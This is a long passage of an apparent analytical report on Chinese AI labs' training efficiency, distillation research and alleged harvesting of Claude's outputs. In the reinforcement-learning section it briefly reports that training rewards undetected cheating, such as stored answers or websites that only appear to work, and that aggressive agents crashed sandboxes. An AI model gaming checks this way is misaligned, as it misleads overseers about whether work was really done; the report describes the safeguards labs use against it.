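2. A small, fast component called an indexer scores the merged entries for their relevance to the current token.
3. The model applies full attention to the 1,024 best entries and to the last 128 tokens, which it also keeps unmerged.

The remaining layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the merged entries. In a text of a million tokens, they read about 7,800 entries, while the sparse layers select their 1,024 from 250,000.

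DeepSeek estimates that at this length V4-Pro needs 27% as much calculation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. Part of the reduction comes from shorter number formats, because DeepSeek counts a low-precision operation as less calculation than a high-precision one. On short texts, V4-Pro should need more calculation than V3.2, because attention accounts for little of the total and V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for V3.2.

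Osmonbekov quotes the analyst Brendan Burke, who says Chinese labs cut the complexity of attention by an order of magnitude while American labs at first relied on large amounts of compute to run an inefficient technique. For very long texts, DeepSeek's figures support the claim about Chinese labs. The claim about American labs is hard to check, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from 2025 are some evidence against it, because they restrict half of their attention layers to the last 128 tokens.

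### Kimi Delta Attention

Moonshot removes the growing cache from most layers altogether. Attention runs as several parallel calculations called heads, and for each head Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) keeps a table S of 128 × 128 numbers. For every token, it does four things:

1. Fade: S ← Diag(α) S
2. Erase: S ← S − βk(kᵀS)
3. Write: S ← S + βkvᵀ
4. Read: output = qᵀS

Here α holds 128 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each row of the table, so some rows keep information much longer than others. The number β sets how strongly the new token overwrites what the table holds under a similar key. If a program sets a variable to 5 and later to 7, the erase step can remove the 5 before the model writes the 7.

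The table never grows, so the millionth token takes no more work than the tenth. But a table of fixed size can't store a million tokens exactly, so K3 has roughly one MLA layer for every three KDA layers. At a million tokens its cache takes about 28 gigabytes, compared with 107 if all 93 layers used MLA. Below about 2,900 tokens, the fixed tables take up more memory than they save.

KDA builds on Gated DeltaNet, a design by researchers at MIT and Nvidia that fades the whole table at a single rate. Moonshot compared the two on small artificial tasks. On two of them, reversing a sequence and recalling the value paired with a key, KDA reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, K3 scored 90.4% when it kept its whole history and 91.2% when it condensed the history after 300,000 tokens. Keeping the full history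 therefore did little harm but gave no advantage over condensing it.

Moonshot kept full attention in the MLA layers, although DeepSeek and Z.ai have moved to sparse attention. Chen and colleagues report that the Moonshot researcher Jianlin Su said this was because the company had not found a better design and didn't want to change too many parts at once.

### Training with fewer bits

Training with 8-bit numbers (FP8) doubles an H100's peak speed, but eight bits can represent at most 256 values, so rounding can wipe out small differences. DeepSeek divides its tables of numbers into blocks and gives each block its own scale, so an extreme value reduces precision only in its own block. It also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters. In DeepSeek's 2024 tests for V3, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

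The real saving is less than twofold, because some steps still use 16 or 32 bits and chips spend time waiting for data. DeepSeek and Moonshot go further in post-training by adapting their models to four-bit parameters. On existing chips, DeepSeek's four-bit parameters save memory but don't raise the peak speed of calculation. DeepSeek expects future hardware could make these operations a third more efficient.

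### How much the designs save together

Part of K3's 2.5-fold gain also comes from a change to how layers pass on their results. In a standard network, each layer adds its output to a running total, which gradually dilutes the contribution of the early layers. With K3's Attention Residuals, each layer can give different weights to earlier groups of layers. Chen and colleagues estimate that the benefit is equivalent to using 1.25 times as much compute. If the gains multiply, Moonshot's other changes, including those to the training data, account for the remaining factor of two.

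Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in the year between K2 and K3 is about the field's usual pace. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language modelling had been halving about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain per year. The gain is therefore not evidence that Moonshot improves faster than its American rivals.

DeepSeek's progress is harder to reduce to one number. Before post-training, V4-Flash beats V3.2 on 17 of 24 tests in DeepSeek's own comparison, though it uses 13 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion. By the rule of thumb, its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter less than that of DeepSeek-V3, on which V3.2 is based. But V4-Flash trained on more than twice as many tokens as V3, so more and better data may account for much of the improvement.

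### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek's best-known contribution to post-training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method of reinforcement learning that it introduced in 2024 and later used for R1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse the attempt was than the rest of its group:

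advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to their advantages and within a limit on how far the model can change in one step.

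The older standard method, PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017, usually trains a second network to predict the reward. That network can be as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it avoids the memory and computation a second network needs.

The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. If a model solves a task a quarter of the time, 68% of groups of four contain both successes and failures. If it solves the task 1% of the time, only 4% of groups of four do, and only 47% of groups of 64. Hard tasks therefore require many more attempts. GRPO in its basic form also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so one late mistake in a long task penalizes all the good steps before it.

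OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, four months before R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much. DeepSeek thus found and published a way to reach an ability that OpenAI had already demonstrated, using little computing power.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

To train a model as an agent, a developer needs environments where the model can act. For a programming task, the environment is usually a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that holds the software the model must fix. The model issues a command, the sandbox runs it and returns the output, and this repeats for up to hundreds of steps. A program then tests the result and sets the reward.

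Chinese labs do this on a very large scale. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once on a single cluster. Moonshot created more than 51 million sandboxes while training and testing K3. Its earlier sandboxes shared parts of the host computer's operating system, and aggressive agents crashed them, so Moonshot switched to full virtual machines. It also copies a finished sandbox before scoring the attempt, so scoring can't alter the original.

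The checks have to be strict because reinforcement learning also rewards cheating that goes unnoticed. In tasks that ask for faster chip software, Moonshot penalises programs that store answers from earlier runs or cut numerical precision. A website that doesn't build, or only appears to work, gets no reward. For work that a program can't check, such as writing, DeepSeek has the model itself judge attempts against written criteria, and trains this skill along with the model's others.

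Generating the attempts usually takes more chip time than training on them, even though it takes only a third as much arithmetic per token. During generation, as in serving, the chip spends most of its time reading parameters from memory, which leaves most of its arithmetic units idle. If generation runs at 5% of peak speed and training at 35%, generation takes 2.3 times as long as training, or 70% of the total time. Generation's share is even higher when attempts are very long or when some groups of attempts provide no training signal.

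Chips with fast memory, such as the H20 and the 950DT, therefore suit this work. Different attempts also don't need to exchange data, so they can run on scattered groups of chips. According to its benchmark notes, Moonshot ran some tests on H20s instead of the usual H100s, but the notes don't identify which chips generated K3's training attempts.

Moonshot and DeepSeek each trained separate specialist models, then trained a single final model on those specialists' judgments. This is a form of distillation that doesn't depend on a competitor's model. Moonshot trained nine versions of K3, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists.

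### DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731

The clearest evidence of what post-training can achieve is an update to DeepSeek's smaller model at the end of July 2026. V4-Flash-0731 has the same size and architecture as the April preview of V4-Flash, apart from an added module that speeds up generation, according to Microsoft's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. DeepSeek improved it with another round of fine-tuning. These are some of DeepSeek's own results, as published by NVIDIA:

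| Test | V4-Flash preview | V4-Flash-0731 | V4-Pro preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 61.8 | 82.7 | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 7.3 | 54.4 | 12.8 | 58.0 |
| CyberGym (hacking) | 38.7 | 76.7 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (use of many tools) | 49.7 | 70.3 | 55.9 | 76.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 15.8 | 25.2 | 16.5 | 25.7 |
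| AutomationBench (office automation) | 10.8 | 25.1 | 12.8 | 27.2 |

The updated Flash beat the V4-Pro preview on all nine tests DeepSeek reported, although V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters and uses almost four times as many per token. DeepSeek ran the updated Flash's coding tests in its own agent software, so part of the gain might come from that software. But *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the updated Flash also overtook V4-Pro on independent tests.

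Post-training compensates less for a model's smaller size on tasks that depend on knowing facts. Before post-training, V4-Pro correctly answered 55% of questions on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, and V4-Flash answered 30%. The July results cover only agent tasks, on which reinforcement learning works best. They also can't show how much of the improvement came from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning and how much from data that other models generated.

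### Can efficiency make up for fewer chips?

A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute could match it by using each chip ten times as efficiently. If the lab finds a method that makes training 2.5 times as efficient, the effective gap shrinks from tenfold to fourfold, but it returns to tenfold once the rival adopts the same method. Chinese methods therefore narrow the gap only to the extent that better-equipped labs can't use them and don't already have equivalents.

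| Method | Earlier work | Chinese addition | Known American use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts | Google's mixtures of experts | small experts, shared experts and better balancing | OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemini are mixtures of experts |
| Compressed and sparse attention | Google's multi-query attention | MLA, selection by an indexer, merged entries | none disclosed by the frontier labs |
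| Kimi Delta Attention | Gated DeltaNet | a separate fading rate for each row | none disclosed by the frontier labs |
| FP8 training | Nvidia's FP8 hardware and software | scaling by blocks in a very large model | Meta's Llama 4 |
| GRPO | OpenAI's PPO | the group's average instead of a second network | the Allen Institute's Olmo 3; the frontier labs don't disclose their methods |

Chinese labs have made real advances in efficiency, and developers elsewhere build on them. The family of open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026) follows DeepSeek's arrangement of experts. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), South Korea's A.X K2 uses DeepSeek's MLA, and its developers chose the number of attention heads partly because of Moonshot's findings. In *Complex KDA* (2026), a largely European team extends Moonshot's attention design. Chinese labs also use ideas from abroad. DeepSeek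 credits OpenAI's 2025 work for a technique that stabilised V4's training, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot use Muon, a training method first developed in the United States.

Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that efficiency probably couldn't offset a tenfold gap in compute. A shortage of chips does push labs to try risky ideas that save compute, while a lab planning an enormous training run has more to lose from an untested design. But finding such ideas takes many experiments, which also need chips. Some improvements also save more at larger scale, which favours the labs with the most compute. The leading American labs also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs.

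Copying helps labs that are behind, but it takes time. Academics came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several labs followed o1 with their own reasoning models within months. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need another three months for a training run, and the leader would advance in that time. The leaders can also copy Chinese labs, which make this easy by publishing their methods and weights. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying gives labs with less compute enough of an advantage to close the gap.

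Labs with more chips can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the Moonshot team's work on optimising low-level chip software. But American labs can do the same with stronger models and far more chips.

The Chinese labs' own results are consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion. DeepSeek wrote in its V4 report that the model's reasoning trailed the best models by three to six months. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, K3 scored 23.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3%.

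Even so, K3 came closer to the leading American models than a tenfold gap in compute would suggest. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, so five months before K3's release a leading lab would have had a little over half its July compute. If Moonshot had a tenth of the leader's July total and matched the leader's level of five months earlier, it got five to six times as much out of its compute as the leader had then. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain over K2 can't alone explain this, because American methods were improving too. The rest could come from spending a larger share of its compute on the final model, from rented or smuggled chips missing from the estimates, or from learning from American models' answers.

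## What distillation can and cannot transfer

Distillation can make a model reason much better with very little data. In 2025, training on 1,000 worked solutions from Google's Gemini raised a 32-billion-parameter student model's score on a mathematics competition from 27% to 50%. In 2023, researchers trained student models on far more text from ChatGPT, and the models sounded like ChatGPT but gained no knowledge. How much a student model gains depends on what it can already do and on how much of the teacher model the student's developer can see.

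### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Before it writes a token, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A developer who has these probabilities can train a student to match all of them, not just the token the teacher chose. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and used this formula:

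qᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Here zᵢ is the teacher's score for option i, qᵢ is the resulting probability, and T is a setting called the temperature. With scores of 5, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 95%, 5% and 1%, while a temperature of 5 gives 52%, 29% and 19%. The higher temperature helps the student learn which wrong answers the teacher scores as nearly right.

Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities p are from the teacher's probabilities q. It has two versions:

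forward KL = Σ q log(q ÷ p)

reverse KL = Σ p log(p ÷ q)

Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they correct mistakes differently. Forward KL changes a token's score in proportion to q − p, the teacher's probability minus the student's. With reverse KL, the change is scaled by p, so the score hardly moves if the student gives the token almost no probability. For example, if there are two possible tokens and the teacher gives one of them 90% while the student gives it 0.01%, the upward push on that token's score is about 0.9 with forward KL and 0.001 with reverse KL.

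Hinton and his co-authors tested distillation on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors when it learned from the correct labels alone, and a larger one made 67. After training to match the larger network's probabilities, the small network made 74. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test images. It had learned which features belong to a 3 from the larger network's probabilities for images of other digits.

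### Learning from text, grades and scored attempts

If the developer has only the teacher's text, it can fine-tune the student to reproduce that text. The loss for a question x and a teacher's answer y is:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Training penalizes the student for assigning a low probability to any token yₜ of the teacher's answer, given the tokens before it. Over many samples, this has the same effect as minimizing forward KL, but each example contains only one of the outputs the teacher could have produced. The text may be just an answer or may include a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before it answers.

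A teacher can also act as a judge, whose grades for the student's attempts serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning.

On-policy distillation also starts from the student's own attempts, but the teacher scores every token. This helps because a student that has only read the teacher's solutions never learns how to continue after one of its own mistakes. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) uses this reward for each token:

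A = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability), limited to between −1 and 1

If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 30%, the reward is log(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.4, and training makes the token more likely. A developer that owns the teacher can easily train a student this way, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do when they combine their specialist models.

A developer that pays for access to someone else's model can use fewer of these methods:

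| Form of distillation | What it needs from the teacher | Possible through a paid interface |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | probabilities for all tokens | usually not |
| Fine-tuning on text | answers and, ideally, full reasoning | yes, but often only with summarized reasoning |
| Teacher as judge | grades or written comments | yes |
| On-policy scoring of each token | probabilities for the student's own tokens | usually not |

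Developers of closed models rarely reveal the models' probabilities. Even if they did, a student from another model family would often split text into different tokens, making the probabilities hard to match, as *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) points out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also show customers only summaries of their models' reasoning. Customers can still see a model's commands and edits when it works as an agent.

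Grades and advice can replace some of the missing information. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used text from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write grading criteria and judge attempts by Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model. Qwen3-4B gained between 21 and 41 percentage points on four mathematics contests, but less than one point on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) let a student model consult a closed model during long agent tasks, then tested the student without that help. The student succeeded in 59.8% of tasks after learning from scores on its own attempts, 55.4% after learning to imitate the responses it had written with the closed model's help, and 52.1% after learning only from its own unaided successes. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit of on-policy distillation through text alone.

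### From imitating ChatGPT to copying reasoning

In 2023, many developers believed they could cheaply match ChatGPT by training open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, a model trained on the most data also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the same model before imitation training.

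The student models' factual knowledge didn't improve. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15% after training on broad ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT scored 31%. Scores on this and other tests rose little or not at all with more imitation data, but rose steadily with a larger base model.

Two experiments from early 2025 had very different results. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples selected from the output of its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter student clearly beat a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used only 1,000 examples, with reasoning traces from Gemini. Their students and teachers compare as follows on the AIME, a mathematics competition,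 and GPQA-Diamond:

| Model | Distilled examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | none | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| s1, made to think longer | 1,000 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, teacher of s1 | not applicable | 60.0% | not tested |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | about 800,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, its teacher | not applicable | 79.8% | 71.5% |

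The AIME has only 30 problems, and s1 with longer thinking solved one fewer than Gemini. The researchers chose the 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. A model trained on the whole pool solved one more problem than one trained on the 1,000 examples, but training it took 394 GPU-hours instead of seven.

### Why the later students did so much better

The student models of 2025 started from much stronger base models. The 2023 experiment used GPT-2 and the first Llama models, while s1 started from a Qwen model that could already solve eight of the 30 AIME problems. Muennighoff and colleagues think the model had already learned to reason during pre-training, and that their examples only activated this ability. Their data supports this, because only 54% of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so the student must have learned mainly how to work through a problem.

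Full reasoning traces also helped. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems. The model solved under 1% of them before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on traces from Gemini, Claude or GPT models. Traces helped much less on a harder set of problems, where the model was too weak to learn much from them. It solved 11% after training on answers alone and 12% to 16% after training on traces.

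The 2023 students were also trained to imitate ChatGPT on every subject, while s1 and DeepSeek's students were trained mainly to reason. Narrow imitation had already worked in 2023. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score on that benchmark rose to 27%, whereas broad imitation had lowered it to 15%.

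The amount of text used in distillation limits how much knowledge it can add. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, they contained eight billion tokens, about 0.02% of the 35 trillion Meituan used to pre-train LongCat 2.0.

### Skills and facts

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, October 2026) separated reasoning skill from knowledge in a controlled experiment. It used 25 invented arithmetic operations whose results came from tables of random digits, so a model could learn them only by memorizing. The student models knew 20 of the operations and could apply them one after another. One teacher model knew the other five. Another knew only the same 20 as the students but could solve branching calculations, in which a model must keep an intermediate result and use it later.

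After on-policy distillation with reverse KL, student models whose teacher could do branching calculations solved 79% of such calculations with structures the students had never seen. Students in a control group, whose teacher had no extra skill, solved 0.7%. Students whose teacher had extra knowledge answered 13% of single questions about the new operations and 0.5% of questions that chained several of them. On ordinary questions, the same method raised competition mathematics scores by 6.5 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

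When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, the students learned many more of the new facts, as the two formulas predict. Reverse KL has little effect on answers that the student gives almost no probability. Fine-tuning on text works like forward KL, so a lab that buys a closed model's answers can teach its student new facts, but only those that appear in the answers.

On-policy distillation seems mostly to make a student more reliable at things it can already do occasionally. *Solving Without Stopping* distilled an 8-billion-parameter model into three smaller ones and measured the share of problems each student had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before training. In all 27 comparisons, the trained student's success rate on a single attempt stayed below that share. The gains came almost entirely from problems the student had sometimes solved before. The share solved at least once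 rose clearly for only two students. It rose from 40% to 70% for the largest student on a hard mathematics competition, and from 74.5% to 94.5% for the smallest on school mathematics, where it learned to write its answer down.

In the same experiment, the student model's size made a large difference. When the models answered without reasoning at length, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 92% of the teacher's score and the 0.6-billion-parameter student reached 55%.

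### Agent skills and unfamiliar tasks

For agent work, the most thorough public study is *OpenThoughts-Agent* by Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), which reports more than 100 experiments on training data. The final model was Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on 100,000 records of Z.ai's GLM-4.7 doing programming and command-line tasks. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B's average score on seven benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%.

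The researchers kept five of the seven benchmarks out of their experiments until the end. The average score on these five rose by about 22 points, as much as on the two benchmarks used during development. Distilled agent skills can therefore carry over to new kinds of task. Some of the gain may come from learning to operate the agent software, which the original Qwen model handled poorly.

More data helps if it contains new tasks. Raoof and colleagues saw no clear improvement when they went from 31,600 records to 100,000 by recording more attempts at the same tasks. When they also rewrote some of the tasks to create thousands of variants, the larger set added 7.7 points on a sample of SWE-Bench Verified and 5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in chemistry. Increasing the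 training set from 50,000 examples to 360,000 raised the score on the trained task from 19.3 to 32.5, with no sign of levelling off, while results on unrelated tasks fell slightly.

Other distilled agents also do worse in conditions less like their training data. *Orchard* (2026) describes a coding agent trained on 107,000 records from two Chinese models. The agent solved 64.3% of problems on SWE-Bench Verified, where all the programs are in Python, and 51.0% on a version with other programming languages. It also did substantially worse in agent software it had not trained with.

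A stronger model isn't always a better teacher. Raoof and colleagues trained a separate 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 records from each of five teachers. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the five at the tasks, but its student averaged 12% on three benchmarks, compared with 18% for the student of Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and 19% for the student of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This may be because OpenAI hides its model's reasoning, while Z.ai and Moonshot show theirs. Another possible reason is that small students can't follow a very strong model's approach. In *SOD* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter agent got worse when researchers replaced its 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 14-billion-parameter one.

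Student models can also inherit inflated test scores. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that training a teacher on benchmark questions raised its students' scores on that benchmark, even when the students learned from the teacher's text on other topics. A developer can therefore end up with a contaminated model without having used the test questions.

### How much hidden reasoning protects a teacher

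A closed model that shows only summaries of its reasoning is less useful for distillation at first. *The Distillation Game* found that students trained on summaries learned less than those trained on full reasoning traces, but generally more than those trained on answers alone. However, such tests usually measure the student right after distillation, whereas a serious developer would continue with reinforcement learning.

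In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) measured students before and after reinforcement learning. With an open teacher, students trained on material derived from summaries initially did worse than students trained on full traces, but the gap essentially disappeared after reinforcement learning. The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. Another defence, which alters the teacher's text to make it less useful for training, also lost its effect after reinforcement learning unless the alterations ruined the teacher's own answers.

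An imperfect copy of the teacher's reasoning is enough if it lets the student succeed sometimes, because reinforcement learning can then reward the successes. But Javaheri and colleagues trained students this way only on mathematics, and the students had at most 3 billion parameters. Hiding the reasoning might protect a teacher better on long agent tasks, where a developer can't check every step and each attempt takes a lot of computing power.

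### Students that surpass their teachers

A student that imitates its teacher perfectly also copies the teacher's mistakes. To do better, it needs something the teacher's average answer doesn't contain.

Training a student only on its teacher's successful attempts can provide a little of this. In *RLiD* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained this way solved 69.3% of number puzzles, compared with 67.4% for its teacher, though a lead of about two points could easily be chance.

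A student can also combine the teacher's strengths with its own. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model into a much smaller one that had to complete household tasks in a text-based simulation. The student's score rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, well above the teacher's 68.9%, then fell to 73.7% as training continued. Most of their other runs showed the same rise and fall.

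The paper explains this with a simple model. Suppose a task requires two correct decisions, so the chance of success is the chance of getting the first right multiplied by the chance of getting the second right. The teacher gets each decision right 83% of the time and succeeds in 69% of tasks. The student gets one right 99% of the time and the other only 10%, so it succeeds in about 10% of tasks. If distillation first raises the student's weak decision to 83%, its success rate reaches 0.99 × 0.83, or 82%. Further imitation then lowers the strong decision from 99% to 83%, and the student's success rate falls to the teacher's 69%.

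Zhong and colleagues preserved the student model's advantage by turning off imitation wherever the student had succeeded with a choice the teacher rated lower. Their student models scored up to 20 points higher than the teacher. The method requires knowing whether each attempt succeeded, and that information comes from the task, not the teacher.

Reinforcement learning uses the same information more fully. Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes a large model that came close to DeepSeek-R1 on several reasoning tests after fine-tuning on reasoning from teacher models, but needed reinforcement learning to overtake R1, particularly on GPQA.

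Reinforcement learning works better after some distillation. On three agent benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model in *OpenThoughts-Agent* averaged 2.7% at the start and 3.6% after reinforcement learning alone. Distillation alone raised the average to 15.1%, and adding reinforcement learning afterward raised it to 21.7%. Without distillation, the model succeeded too rarely to get useful rewards.

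Experiments have given conflicting results on whether distillation or reinforcement learning works better on its own. Reinforcement learning won almost all of the comparisons by Javaheri and colleagues, while DeepSeek found that distillation worked better. The likely reason is the difference in the gap between teacher and student. DeepSeek's teacher, R1, has 671 billion parameters and was far ahead of its 32-billion-parameter student. Javaheri and colleagues usually used a 14-billion-parameter teacher that had itself been trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions.

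### What a lab with a strong base model can gain

Labs such as Moonshot and DeepSeek are well placed to benefit from distillation because their base models already contain much of the knowledge and skill that a teacher model's examples can activate. A modest set of examples could give a model a good starting point for reinforcement learning on a new kind of task and help it avoid many failed attempts. This would help most on long agent tasks, where a model that starts without examples may almost never succeed.

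But the lab may not want to imitate as much as possible. Nvidia started reinforcement learning from an earlier version of its distilled model because the final result was better, even though later versions scored higher before this training. The best 8-billion-parameter model in *OpenThoughts-Agent* also used 10,000 distilled examples followed by reinforcement learning. It averaged slightly higher on seven benchmarks than a model distilled from 100,000 examples.

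The benefit should shrink as the student approaches the teacher, because the teacher does better on fewer tasks, but some benefit can remain. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) used distillation during pre-training and found that weaker teachers still improved stronger students on unfamiliar text and later tasks. However, every smaller teacher made an 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting the kind of text it had trained on.

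Distillation alone could produce a model that beats its teacher on some narrow tasks, but probably not in general. To overtake the teacher and stay ahead, a lab would need its own tasks, reliable ways to check the results, and enough compute for reinforcement learning. In fields where answers are hard to check, the lab would be less able to correct the teacher's mistakes. These conclusions come mostly from student models with no more than 32 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so how much distillation would help a model like K3 remains uncertain. A lab that relied on distillation alone would have to wait for access to each new teacher before it could start catching up.

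## How much Chinese labs have distilled, and how much it explains

Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of harvesting answers from its Claude models in about 45 million exchanges. US government agencies have accused six companies and call distillation the core of those companies' AI development. There is good evidence that Chinese labs train on American models' answers, but nobody has shown how much of their progress comes from it. The published estimates use phrases such as "in significant part" or "the main reason" instead of numbers.

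### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and of finding new ways to hide what it was doing. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Mahmood, who testified to the committee in April, quotes the memo's phrase "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

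Anthropic published figures on distillation later that February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the letter, which Reuters obtained.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic |
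|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agent work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agent work, software engineering, long tasks |

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. In those 45 days it produced far more exchanges than Anthropic had attributed to the other three companies combined. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used it through tens of thousands of false accounts and through services that resell access.

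Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, the technical data attached to each request, and information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and data from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

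The requests match the kinds of distillation a paying customer can do. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.

No outsider has checked the counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, treats them as the provider's allegations. Another problem is that a company selling access to a model can't easily tell from the traffic whether a customer intends to train on the answers, as Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka, two researchers who write about language models, told Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter.

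Some of the exchanges may be ordinary use. The US agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software development. The agent sends a separate request for every step. If 100 programmers ran agents that sent 300 requests a day each, they would reach Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in about 113 working days. But Anthropic describes near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and programmers at work don't produce that pattern. The accusation of distillation is probably true of much of the traffic, though the share that ended up in training data is unknown.

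### The US government's case against six companies

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of distillation on an "industrial scale", as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. He was more cautious about the results, writing in his memo that distillation could yield much cheaper products that seem to match the originals on certain benchmarks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. After Moonshot released K3 in July, Kratsios accused the company of training it on the best answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

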